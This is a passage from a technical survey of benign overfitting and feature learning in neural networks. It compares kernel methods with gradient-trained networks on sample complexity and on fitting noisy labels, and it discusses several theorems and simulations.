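Donhauser and colleagues also explain why some earlier theorems seemed to show that kernels can learn more. Those theorems assume that the target's RKHS norm stays bounded as $d$ grows, but for several common kernels even the norm of the coordinate $x_1$ grows without limit. For uniform inputs on a sphere, a degree-$k$ polynomial of variance 1 has squared norm $M_k/\gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is the kernel's weight on that degree. In the example with $d=100$ and trained biases, the squared norm is about 240 for a linear target and 6.5 million for the cubic. The kernel can still learn some targets whose norm grows, such as linear functions once $n$ is well above $d$.

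### One large gradient step

A network that moves its hidden weights can learn the relevant directions from the labels. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, 2022) analysed the first gradient step on the hidden layer when $n$, $d$ and $N$ grow in proportion. They then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh samples.

The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix. Every neuron moves along the same direction, $X^\top y$, by an amount proportional to its output weight. This direction estimates the linear part of the target from the sample, so if the target depends on one direction $u$ and has a linear part, the step turns the neurons towards $u$.

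How much this helps depends on the step size. After a step of constant size, the new features predict better than the random ones but no better than the best linear function of the inputs. A step of order $\sqrt N$ changes the hidden weights by about as much as their total initial size. For some targets, the error then falls below the lower limit on the initial tangent kernel's error, since that kernel can learn only linear functions at these sample sizes.

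Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, obtained a larger gain by using the quadratic part of the target. They consider polynomials of degree $k$ that depend on $m$ directions, with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. The procedure has three stages:

1. Fit a constant and a linear function to the labels, and subtract them.
2. Take one large step on the hidden weights, with enough weight decay to erase their initial values.
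3. Redraw the biases and train only the output weights, with a penalty on their size.

After the subtraction, the expected gradient for a neuron with weights $w$ is roughly proportional to $Hw$, where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. $H$ acts only on the $m$ relevant directions, so a single step replaces a random vector in $d$ dimensions with a random vector in those $m$ dimensions. The output layer then has to learn only a function of $m$ variables.

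The whole procedure needs about $d^2m+dm^k$ samples, compared with $d^k$ for a kernel. For a degree-4 polynomial in one direction with $d=100$, this is about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. Once the network has learned the directions, fitting a different polynomial of the same degree in those directions takes about $m^k$ samples, regardless of $d$.

The theorem requires $H$ to have full rank on the relevant directions. The cubic $t^3-3t$ fails this condition because its second derivative, $6t$, averages to zero. Its linear part is also zero, so the first step analysed by Ba and colleagues does not reveal $u$ either.

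Damian and colleagues argued that without the condition on $H$, any gradient-based learner would need at least about $d^{k/2}$ samples to learn some degree-$k$ polynomials that depend on only one direction of the input. Their proof covers only methods that use the labels through noisy averages of $y$ times a function of $x$. Later methods need fewer samples because they use nonlinear functions of $y$.

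### How many samples it takes to find a direction

Two exponents describe how hard it is to find $u$ when the inputs are Gaussian and the label depends on $t=\langle u,x\rangle$. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) defines the information exponent as the lowest positive degree in the target's Hermite expansion, and the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent achievable by applying a function to the labels.

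The information exponent of $t^3-3t$ is 3. One pass of stochastic gradient descent with squared loss then needs about $d^2$ samples, which a signal-to-noise count explains:

- A random neuron has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $u$. For a target of degree 3, the expected gradient along $u$ is proportional to the square of this overlap, or $1/d$.
- The gradient from one sample has a squared length of about $d$, nearly all of it noise, and averaging over $n$ samples reduces this to $d/n$.
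- The squared alignment of the averaged gradient with $u$ is therefore about $(1/d^2)/(d/n)=n/d^3$. A random vector already has a squared alignment of $1/d$, so the step helps only if $n$ exceeds $d^2$.

Learning a function with information exponent $k\geq 2$ generally requires about $d^{k-1}$ samples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives the same scaling for the number of steps that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs.

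Transforming the labels makes the cubic much easier to learn. With $y=(t^3-3t)/\sqrt6$, the average of $yt$ is zero, but the average of $y^3t$ is about 22, so the cubed labels correlate linearly with $t$ and the generative exponent is 1. Independent, symmetric label noise does not change the average of $y^3t$, although it makes the sample estimate less precise.

Gradient descent can implicitly transform the labels if it uses each sample more than once. The first step on a sample shifts a neuron's weights by a multiple of $yx$. This shifts the neuron's input at that sample by a multiple of $y\|x\|^2$, so the next gradient on the sample contains nonlinear functions of $y$. The step must be large enough for this shift to matter, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate determines which exponent governs training. When the generative exponent is 1 or 2,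 using each sample twice reduces the number of samples needed to about $d$.

In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this to every generative exponent $s$. Their training method finds $u$ from about $d^{s/2}$ or $d$ samples, whichever is larger. Up to logarithmic factors, this sample count matches a lower bound for polynomial-time algorithms that use the data only through noisy averages. Every polynomial target has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, so order $d$ samples are enough to find its direction.

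For the cubic with $d=100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample sizes are:

| Method | Samples | At $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel with positive constant weight on degree 3 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| One pass of gradient descent, squared loss | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| Gradient training that uses nonlinear functions of the labels | $d$ | 100 |

Some targets remain hard for all these methods. The function $t^2e^{-t^2}$ has a generative exponent of 4, so the method of Chen and colleagues needs about $d^2$ samples. A kernel needs about $d^4$ samples before it learns anything beyond the average. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), strong label noise makes some targets computationally hard even though their generative exponent is only 2.

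### Several directions at once

When the target depends on several directions of the input, training must find all of them before the strongest one dominates. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can find them all for a broad class of polynomial targets, with nearly order $d$ samples and order $d^2$ computing time. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise.

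The hidden weights start very small, so the network's output stays near zero during the first stage. Each gradient step then multiplies every neuron's weight vector by the same matrix, an average of $xx^\top$ weighted by a function of the label. This matrix has eigenvalues of constant size in the relevant directions and, because of sampling noise, eigenvalues of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the others, so repeated multiplication suppresses the noise.

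A random neuron starts with an overlap of only $1/\sqrt d$ with a relevant direction. After $T$ steps the signal exceeds the noise if $n$ is above about

$$d^{\,1+1/T}\kappa^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant eigenvalue. With $\kappa=1$ and $d=100$, this is 10,000 samples for one step, 1000 for two and about 320 for four. With unequal eigenvalues, too many steps make all neurons line up with the strongest direction and lose the weakest. The best number of steps grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$.

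The loss function determines how the labels enter the matrix, which must have a positive eigenvalue in every relevant direction. For the sum of two degree-4 Hermite polynomials in different directions, squared loss fails this condition, but the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, can satisfy it. The odd cubic fails the condition under any loss that treats positive and negative errors alike, so Zhang and colleagues do not cover it under squared or Huber loss, although the method of Chen and colleagues does.

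These theorems are about learning the target. None of them establishes benign overfitting, in which a network fits every noisy label and still predicts well. Ba and colleagues fit the output layer by ridge regression, Damian and colleagues penalise its weights, and Chen and colleagues prove only that the hidden weights align with the right direction.

### Targets that suit a fixed kernel

When the target is linear, finding a hidden direction doesn't help, and a kernel can do better than a network that learns features. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trained the hidden layer from almost zero weights, with a smooth activation and $n$, $d$ and $N$ in proportion. The network reached nearly the same excess risk as least squares on the inputs. At $n=2d$, least squares has an excess risk of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, while the interpolating ReLU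 kernel from the earlier linear example has an excess risk of $0.41\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ when signal and noise are equally strong.

A kernel may miss only a small part of a target that it can never learn completely. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a one-neuron network learns a single-neuron target from about $d\log d$ samples, while a kernel's error stays above a positive constant at any sample size that is a fixed power of $d$. For a ReLU neuron, however, about 98% of the squared norm lies in the components of degree 0 to 2, so a kernel with $n$ well above $d^2$ misses only about 2%.

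Alignment between target and kernel also matters in fixed dimension. Li and colleagues call a kernel well aligned with a target if most of the target's squared norm lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. They compare two kernels on $[0,1]$, $\min(x,x')-xx'$ and $\min(x,x')$, for the target $\sin(2\pi x)$. Both kernels have eigenvalues that decay like $i^{-2}$, but the target is an eigenfunction of the first and spreads over infinitely many eigenfunctions of the second. With the best stopping time, the excess risk falls like $n^{-1}$ for the first kernel and $n^{-0.75}$ for the second.

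This advantage disappears if both kernels interpolate noisy labels. Each then connects neighbouring labels with straight lines, so the excess risk still includes two thirds of the noise variance, no matter how well the kernel suits the target.

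## Theorems on fitting noise when the hidden weights move

Once the hidden weights move far from their starting values, no fixed kernel describes the network. In the kernel account, noise is harmless in high dimension because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the network can fit each noisy label almost separately. The theorems on benign overfitting outside the kernel regime also rely on nearly perpendicular inputs, and those below all concern classification. In one dimension, interpolating noisy labels is harmful with or without a fixed kernel.

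### Flipped labels in high dimension

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, study inputs of the form $x=\tilde y\mu+z$. Here $\tilde y=\pm1$ is the true class, $\mu$ is a fixed vector, and $z$ is random with variance of order 1 in each of the $d$ coordinates. A small share $q$ of the labels is wrong, and which ones are wrong may depend on the input. The network has one hidden layer of any width and a smoothed leaky ReLU, an activation whose slope never falls below some positive constant. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the hidden weights from very small starting values. Up to constants, the theorem requires

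$$d\ge\max\big(n\|\mu\|^2,\;n^2\log n\big),\qquad \|\mu\|^2\ge\log n .$$

The network then fits every label, wrong ones included, and its test error is at most $q+2\exp(-c\,n\|\mu\|^4/d)$ for some constant $c>0$.

A linear classifier shows where the exponent comes from. Let $n=100$, $d=100{,}000$ and $\|\mu\|^2=100$, with ten flipped labels, and let $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$. The 90 correct samples each add $\mu$ and the ten flipped ones subtract it, so $w$ contains $80\mu$. At a new input from the positive class, this signal contributes $80\times100=8000$. The random parts of the samples contribute about $\sqrt{nd}\approx3200$ with either sign, so the classifier misclassifies about 0.7% of new inputs. At a training input with a flipped label, the sample's own term contributes $\|x_i\|^2\approx100{,}000$ in favour of the wrong label, which outweighs the signal. The classifier fits all ten flipped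 labels and still predicts well. In general the signal is of order $n\|\mu\|^2$ and the noise of order $\sqrt{nd}$, and the square of their ratio is $n\|\mu\|^4/d$. The classifier fits the flipped labels as long as $d$ exceeds $n\|\mu\|^2$.

The logistic loss gives more weight to samples that the network fits badly, but Frei and colleagues prove that a few flipped labels do not dominate training as a result. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a step that improves the fit at one sample barely affects the others, so a badly fitted sample catches up and then loses its extra weight. The losses of any two samples therefore stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. The flipped samples may still have larger losses than the rest, by up to that factor, which is why the theorem needs $q$ to be below some small constant.

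The weights leave the kernel regime. After one step they have moved by at least a constant times $\|\mu\|$ relative to their initial size, and they later grow without limit because the logistic loss never reaches zero. The tangent kernel changes too, but its whole matrix stays near-diagonal and can still absorb the noise, as the near-diagonal part of a fixed kernel does in the kernel regime. For any hidden weights, the diagonal entries of the matrix are of order $d$ and the off-diagonal entries are at most of order $\|\mu\|^2+\sqrt{d\log n}$, so under the theorem's conditions each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row.

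Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a similar theorem for the ordinary ReLU, together with a lower bound. Each input consists of two patches of dimension $d$. One contains the signal $\tilde y\mu$, and the other contains Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_p^2$ per coordinate. Each filter of the network looks at both patches, and each label is flipped with probability $q$. The conditions on $d$ are the same up to logarithms, with $\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$ in place of $\|\mu\|^2$, and the width only has to exceed a multiple of $\log n$. Gradient descent drives the training loss to near zero in every case, but the test error depends on the strength of the signal:

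- If $n\|\mu\|^4\ge C_1\sigma_p^4d$, the test error is at most $q+\exp(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C_2\sigma_p^4d))$.
- If $n\|\mu\|^4\le C_3\sigma_p^4d$, the test error is at least $q+0.1$.

The proof decomposes each filter into its starting value, a multiple of $\mu$, and a multiple of each training noise patch. Every sample adds to the coefficient of $\mu$, but only the sample containing a given noise patch adds to that patch's coefficient. The ratio of the $\mu$ coefficient to a noise coefficient stays roughly constant during training, at about $n\|\mu\|^2/(\sigma_p^2d)$ by a rough count, so longer training does not shift the balance towards memorisation.

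If we ignore constants and set $n=100$, $d=100{,}000$ and $\sigma_p=1$, the overfitting becomes benign at $\|\mu\|^2\approx32$, and the theorem applies up to $\|\mu\|^2\approx1000$. More dimensions do not always help, because at a fixed signal strength $d$ must be above $n^2$ for the proof to work and below $n\|\mu\|^4$ for the overfitting to be benign.

In this model, the harmful case arises from the training method, not the data. The signal patch contains no noise, so comparing two training inputs is enough to find the patch they share up to sign, however weak the signal. In the model of Frei and colleagues, noise is added to the signal itself, and with a fixed number of samples no method can learn once $\|\mu\|$ is much smaller than $d^{1/4}$; their bound works down to that limit.

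Both theorems require far more dimensions than samples, while Montanari and Zhong's network needs far more samples than dimensions to learn a linear target. The difference comes from the inputs. On a uniform sphere, all $d$ directions are equally strong and the network has to estimate a coefficient for each, so it must use higher-degree polynomials to fit the noise. With two clusters, one strong direction separates the classes, and the network can use the remaining input coordinates to fit the noise. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, remark that in such settings the networks behave much like linear predictors. The theorems therefore show that benign overfitting can still occur when the hidden weights move, but they don't show that a network can fit noise harmlessly while it learns a nonlinear function.

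### From one dimension to many

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study a single classification task as the input dimension grows from one to large values. The correct label is $+1$ everywhere, and a share $q$ of the training labels is flipped. They use the known result that, once gradient flow on the logistic loss fits every training label, the direction of the network's weight vector converges to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the norm of the weights while giving every training point an output of at least 1 in favour of its label.

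When the input is one-dimensional and uniform on $[0,1]$, such a network misclassifies a share of new inputs between constant multiples of $q^5$ and $\sqrt q$ for large $n$. If the KKT point is also a local minimum of the weight norm, the share is proportional to $q$, because the network's output runs in a straight line from $-1$ at an isolated flipped label to $+1$ at a neighbouring correct one and has the wrong sign on part of that gap. The straight-line fit of a lazily trained network misclassifies a share of exactly $q$ on evenly spaced data. Overfitting is tempered in both cases, and the width does not matter once the network can fit the data.

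Overfitting on the same task becomes benign in high dimension. The result assumes that the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, $q$ is below a constant, and $d$ is at least of order $n^2$ up to logarithms. If the squared norm of the weights is within a factor of order $1/\sqrt q$ of the smallest possible, the share of misclassified inputs falls to zero exponentially in $d$.

The proof compares the squared norms required by two ways of fitting the data. The samples are nearly perpendicular, so without large biases the hidden weights have to align with every positive sample separately, and the squared norm is at least of order $n$. With large biases, the network outputs $+1$ by default and needs hidden weights only for the flipped samples, which reduces the squared norm to order $qn$. For $n=1000$ and $q=0.05$, that means fitting 50 flipped samples instead of 950 unflipped ones. The default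 output corresponds to the smooth kernel in the earlier constructions, and the fit to the flipped samples corresponds to the spikes.

This solution is unavailable without biases. Kornowski and colleagues prove that if a network without biases fits even one flipped label, it is wrong on at least half of all new inputs when it has two neurons, and its error is at least $2^{-N}$ for any width $N$. Their positive result covers only a constant target and assumes that training finds a solution of nearly minimal norm. A version for arbitrary KKT points fixes the output weights and requires $q$ to be at most of order $1/N^2$ and $d$ at least of order $n^4N^4$. They leave open every fixed dimension above 1 and dimensions that grow more slowly than $n^2$.

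Regression in one dimension can turn out worse than it does with a kernel. Joshi and colleagues consider the ReLU network of unlimited width that fits all labels with the smallest weights, biases included. It minimises

$$\int\sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx$$

over all functions that fit the data. No kernel has this function as its interpolator. The straight-line fit bends at every training input. Where it bends the same way at two inputs in a row, merging the two bends into one between them leaves the function unchanged outside the gap and lowers the cost, because $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is convex. The merged function overshoots the labels inside the gap.

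Suppose four neighbouring inputs have labels 0, 1, 1, 0, with a middle gap of 0.001 and outer gaps of 0.0001. The straight-line fit equals 1 across the middle gap. After merging, the two outer segments extend into that gap with slopes of 10,000 and −10,000 and meet halfway across, at a height of 6.

With random inputs, these peaks make the squared error infinite in the limit. A peak of height $H$ requires unusually short gaps on both sides, each with probability of order $1/H$, so such peaks occur with frequency of order $1/H^2$. The average of $H^p$ is therefore of order $1/(2-p)$ for $p<2$ and infinite for $p\ge2$. This rough count agrees with the theorems of Joshi and colleagues, in which overfitting is tempered for absolute error, or any power of it below 2, and catastrophic for squared error. On evenly spaced inputs, where no gap is unusually short, overfitting is tempered for every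 power.

With squared error and random inputs, the straight-line kernel interpolator from the earlier section has an excess error of only two thirds of the noise variance, so letting the hidden weights move turns tempered overfitting into catastrophic overfitting. This result applies to the smallest-norm network, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds that network in regression.

### Minima that large steps cannot reach

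Gradient descent with a fixed step size $s$ can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix there is at most $2/s$. At a sharper minimum, small deviations grow from step to step. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, show that this can exclude interpolation altogether. For a ReLU network with one input that fits every label, the largest eigenvalue is at least

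$$1+2\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx ,$$

where $g$ is a weight that depends on the training inputs and falls to zero at the edges of the data. On an even grid, with labels that are pure noise, the slope of any interpolator changes by order $n\sigma_\varepsilon$ at order $n$ places, so the integral is of order $n^2\sigma_\varepsilon$. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at an interpolator unless $s$ is at most of order $1/(n^2\sigma_\varepsilon)$. With 1000 samples and unit noise, that is about one in a million.

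This bound holds at every width. It is consistent with Lai and colleagues' proof that wide networks interpolate noisy labels on a grid, because that proof uses gradient flow. Qiao and colleagues put no factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front of the sum over neurons. With that factor, the same calculation raises the largest step size that allows interpolation to order $\sqrt N/(n^2\sigma_\varepsilon)$, so a network wider than about $n^4$ can interpolate with steps of ordinary size. Large steps therefore rule out interpolation only when the network is too narrow for lazy training.

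The remaining stable solutions can predict well. Suppose the target's slope has bounded total variation and a solution fits the data at least as well as the target does. Then the solution's mean squared error at training inputs away from the edges is of order $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. No kernel method can guarantee as fast a rate for such targets. But these networks have not fitted the noise, so their accuracy is not an example of benign overfitting. Qiao and colleagues also do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution.

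This protection against fitting noise weakens quickly as the input dimension $d$ grows. For inputs uniform in a ball and bounded labels and outputs, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* gives an upper bound of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ on the gap between training and test error at stable minima. It also proves that no guarantee can improve faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. An interpolator has a gap of at least $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, so in any fixed dimension bounded stable minima cannot interpolate noise once $n$ is large enough. But in 10 dimensions, halving the upper bound takes about four million times as many samples. The bound weakens because a neuron active only near the surface of the ball responds to very few training inputs, so it can have large weights without making the loss much sharper, and a high-dimensional ball has room for very many such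 neurons. Large steps therefore prevent networks from fitting noise in low dimension, where it does the most harm, but guarantee little in high dimension.

Large steps can produce a predictor that does not interpolate the training data even when the labels contain no noise. Ranade and Sahai (2026) studied a linear model with one strong direction in *The Fourth Quadrant*. They found a range of sample sizes in which one pass of stochastic gradient descent predicts well despite a large training error, while the minimum-norm interpolator still predicts badly.

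### Features first, noise later

For larger two-layer networks, the best-developed account of when noise enters is a calculation with methods from statistical physics. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, train both layers of

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^Na_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad\|w_j\|=1,$$

by gradient flow. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a function of one direction $u$ plus noise. They let $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion and then let the width grow, with the number of samples per hidden weight, $n/(Nd)$, held fixed. If the output weights start at order 1, training has three stages:

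1. At times of order 1, the hidden weights turn towards $u$. Training and test error fall together.
2. At times between 1 and $N$, the output weights grow slowly. The training error falls slightly, and the test error stays roughly constant.
3. At times of order $N$ and beyond, the output weights reach order $\sqrt N$ and the training error falls to zero. The test error rises, and the hidden weights lose their alignment with $u$.

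The delay occurs because a network with small output weights cannot fit noise, wherever its hidden weights point. An older theorem of Bartlett bounds the network's correlation with pure noise by a constant times $\bar a\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\bar a$ is the average size of the output weights. Fitting the noise therefore requires $\bar a$ to be at least of order $\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{n/d}$, which is proportional to $\sqrt N$ here. This requirement holds even when the hidden weights move freely, whereas the analogous result of Park and colleagues, that fitting noise requires an RKHS norm of order $\sqrt n$, is for a fixed kernel.

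The separation in time also resembles the one in the kernel regime. In the earlier ReLU example, fitting the noise took about $n/d$ times as long as learning a linear target. Here $n/(Nd)$ is fixed, so the width $N$ is proportional to $n/d$, and the ratio of the two times grows in the same way.

The test error behaves differently during the last stage. Montanari and Urbani also start the output weights at $\gamma\sqrt N$, which corresponds to lazy training. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the network learns the linear part of the target and then fits the noise by moving its hidden weights perpendicular to $u$. Fitting the noise brings the training error to zero and leaves the test error constant. The excess risk is still positive, because it consists of the nonlinear part of the target, which the network never learns, and the nonlinear part of its random starting function. A network that starts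 with small output weights learns the nonlinear part of the target by the end of the first stage, but loses it when the output weights grow enough to fit the noise.

In one of their examples, the noise variance is 0.09 and the nonlinear part of the target has variance 1/6. (They halve squared errors, but the figures here are not halved.) After the first stage the test error is close to 0.09, the lowest possible value. At interpolation their approximate formula gives between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on how large the output weights have to become. Overfitting is then tempered, and early stopping helps more than it does for a kernel, because it preserves features that later training destroys. The best time to stop is the end of the first stage. Overfitting begins at times of order $N$, so larger networks leave more time to stop, provided the sample grows with the width.

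Most of this rests on an approximation that replaces each training error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Montanari and Urbani prove two parts of this account without the approximation. For bounded activations, they show that the gap between test and training error at time $t$ is at most of order $(1+t)^2/\sqrt N$, so overfitting cannot begin before times of order $N^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this guarantees a delay of about 10 time units at $N=10{,}000$, while the approximate theory predicts about 10,000. They also prove that the equations for the first stage hold up to times of order $(\log N)^{1/3}$. No one has yet proved the loss of features in the last stage.

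### Noise in directions that the test set does not see

Litman and Guo (2026) give a more general explanation in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They allow any network whose outputs are twice differentiable in the weights, which includes many deep architectures but not ReLU networks, and they let the tangent kernel change during training. They use "reservoir" for the set of directions in the space of training outputs along which training removes no error. Their central result is that error in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction.

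The proof is short. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of gradients at the training inputs at time $t$, so that the kernel matrix is $J_tJ_t^\top$. For squared loss, let $P_t$ be the matrix that carries the initial training errors to those at time $t$. The part of the error that starts along a direction $h$ shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|P_th\|^2=-\frac2n\,\|J_t^\top P_th\|^2 .$$

If it never shrinks, $J_t^\top P_th$ is zero throughout training. The effect of $h$ on a test prediction contains the same factor, so that effect is also zero.

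Litman and Guo's definitions do not support their account of benign overfitting as noise that sits in the reservoir at interpolation. The reservoir contains error that training has not removed, so a network that has fitted every label has none of its initial error there. Their result explains why noise is harmless when a network has not fitted it, but benign overfitting concerns fitted noise, whose effect on test predictions has to be small without being exactly zero. High-dimensional kernels achieve this with spikes, and the reservoir theorem does not show that other networks do.

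For noise that training does fit, they give a separate argument about stochastic gradient descent. Under a stability assumption, noise moves test predictions by at most order $T/\sqrt n+\sqrt{sT/b}$ in time $T$, while a true signal moves them by order $T$. Here $s$ is the step size and $b$ is the number of samples per step. This compares speeds and does not bound the final error. With a fixed kernel, fitting the noise takes time of order $n$ or more, and by then the bound is at least of order $\sqrt n$.

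They also prove that, under squared loss, the changes in the test predictions are an exact linear function of the changes in the training outputs, even when the kernel changes greatly. For a fixed kernel, the coefficients are the weights $\omega_i(x)$ in the variance formula at the start. When the kernel changes, the coefficients depend on the labels and therefore on the noise, so the formula no longer gives the harm done by noise.

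Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, ask how much the features can change before overfitting stops being benign. They study minimum-norm regression on given features, using a standard approximate formula in which noise adds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,v/(1-v)$ to the excess risk, where $v$ is between 0 and 1. Changing the feature covariance by a matrix of rank $k$, however large its entries, changes $v$ by at most $3k/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The single large gradient step that Ba and colleagues analysed mostly adds a change of rank one. With 1000 samples, a rank-one change moves $v$ by at most 0.003, which suggests that a network can learn a few directions and still fit noise with little harm.

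Small changes spread over many directions can do more damage. Imanov and colleagues construct a change that is negligible relative to the covariance in the usual matrix norms but raises the noise term from nearly zero to $0.17\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Their theorems also take the features as given, but a network trained until it fits the noise learns its features from the same noisy labels, and all its neurons change in the late stage described by Montanari and Urbani.

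### How much of the kernel account survives

The need for high dimension carries over best when the hidden weights move. All the theorems here that prove benign overfitting require $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, because they bound the interactions between training samples one pair at a time. In the linear example above, random signs make most of those interactions cancel, so the true requirement may be weaker. Unlike any of the theorems with moving hidden weights, the kernel theorems cover regression and allow much larger samples, up to high powers of $d$.

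When the hidden weights move, training no longer has the minimum-norm interpolator as its single endpoint, as it does in the kernel account. The solution depends on the step size, the scale of the initial weights and the stopping time, and a network can lose what it learned earlier by the time it fits the training data exactly. Benign overfitting with the tangent kernel therefore doesn't guarantee benign overfitting in a network that learns features, even on the same data.

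## Simulations on synthetic data

With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the target and the noise, so the excess risk can be measured directly. Simulations can therefore show how closely the limiting theorems describe a fit at realistic sizes. Four of the papers discussed above include simulations, and three of those train a network. The fourth solves the kernel or linearised regression directly, which tests the formulas but not whether a trained network matches kernel regression.

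| Run | $d$ | $n$ | Noise variance | What produced the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Zhong, mixed target | 20 | includes 46, 444, 4304 | 0.25 | linearised network |
| Montanari and Zhong, linear target | 500 | 100–4000 | 0.25 | linearised network |
| Montanari and Zhong, appendix | 500 | 100–4000 | 0.0001–0.25 | trained network |
| Ju and colleagues, two targets | 2 | 50 | 0.0002 | linearised and trained networks |
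| Ju and colleagues, noise levels | 2 | 50 and above | 0–0.16 | linearised network |
| Haas and colleagues, circle | 2 | 15 | 0.25 | trained network |
| Haas and colleagues, sphere | 3 | 1000 | 0.5 | kernel |
| Park and colleagues | 3 | 250–4000 | 0.0625 | kernel gradient flow |

### The interpolation threshold in 20 dimensions

Montanari and Zhong drew inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{20}$. Their target was the one-direction example described earlier, with parts of degree 1, 2 and 4. They computed the minimum-norm fit of the linearised ReLU network for many widths and sample sizes, with ten repetitions of each.

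The kernel matrix becomes invertible almost exactly where the number of parameters $Nd$ exceeds $n$, and the training error drops to zero at the same point. With 4304 samples, this happens at about 215 neurons. The theorem requires a further logarithmic factor, which seems unnecessary in the simulation.

Test error peaks sharply at this threshold, and the plot cuts the peak off at 2. The kernel matrix is barely invertible there, so fitting the noise takes very large coefficients. The error falls on both sides of the threshold, but the model interpolates only when $Nd>n$, because below the threshold it has too few parameters to fit every label. As the width grows at fixed $n$, the test error levels off at the value for the infinite-width kernel.

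Montanari and Zhong found that the remaining error stays well above zero even when $n$ is about $d^2=400$. They attribute this to the degree-4 part of the target, which the kernel cannot learn at these sample sizes.

Twenty dimensions are also too few to separate the polynomial degrees cleanly. A sample of 444 is only about twice the number of independent quadratic polynomials (209), and a sample of 4304 is about half the number of independent polynomials of degree 4 (8645). The approximate formula of Mallinar and colleagues, applied to this kernel and target at infinite width, gives the following estimates.

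| $n$ | Estimated excess risk | Noise contribution, as a share of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.49 | 30% |
| 444 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 4304 | 0.10 | 10% |

The noise does more harm at 444 samples than at 46, because 444 is close to the variance peak for quadratic polynomials. The small dimension also changes the target, since a single coordinate on this sphere is not quite Gaussian, so the degree-4 part accounts for about 12% of the target's variance instead of the nominal 20%. The run confirms the threshold and the approach to infinite width, but it is too small to show the excess risk tending to zero.

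### A linear target in 500 dimensions

Montanari and Zhong tested the self-induced ridge more cleanly using a linear target of unit norm with $d=500$. They varied the width from 10 to 1000 with $n=4000$, and separately varied $n$ from 100 to 4000 with the width fixed at 800. For each explicit ridge penalty, the test error of the linearised network closely matches that of linear ridge regression at the larger penalty their theorem predicts.

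By the earlier formula for a linear target, the excess risk of the interpolating network should be about 0.87 at $n=100$, 0.49 at $n=500$ and 0.045 at $n=4000$. The best relative ridge here is 0.25, and the ReLU kernel already supplies 1, so any positive explicit penalty would make predictions worse than exact interpolation.

At this dimension, the noise adds about 12% of its variance to the excess risk when $n=4000$. By the same approximate formula, this share falls to a minimum of about 8% near $n=12{,}000$, then rises towards the quadratic peak near $n=200{,}000$. Getting a lower share before that peak requires increasing $d$ along with $n$.

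The appendix adds a trained network with 800 pairs of hidden neurons and paired initialisation. All the starting weights are standard Gaussian, with no factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front of the sum over neurons. Montanari and Zhong chose this scale, much larger than the default, to put the network in the lazy regime. By a rough calculation, the smallest change to the hidden weights that fits 4000 noisy labels is about a ten-thousandth of their initial length.

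They trained the network with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. At noise standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the network's test error is close to that of both the linearised network and linear ridge regression. Theory does not guarantee this, since Adam need not converge to the minimum-norm solution. The standard argument for lazy training would also require $\alpha\sqrt N$ to be roughly 50,000 times larger than it is here, so the close agreement suggests that the proven conditions are far stricter than necessary.

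However, the target in this run is linear, and the network's nonlinearity only fits noise. The result does not show how closely a trained network follows its kernel on a nonlinear target.

### Learnable and unlearnable targets on a circle

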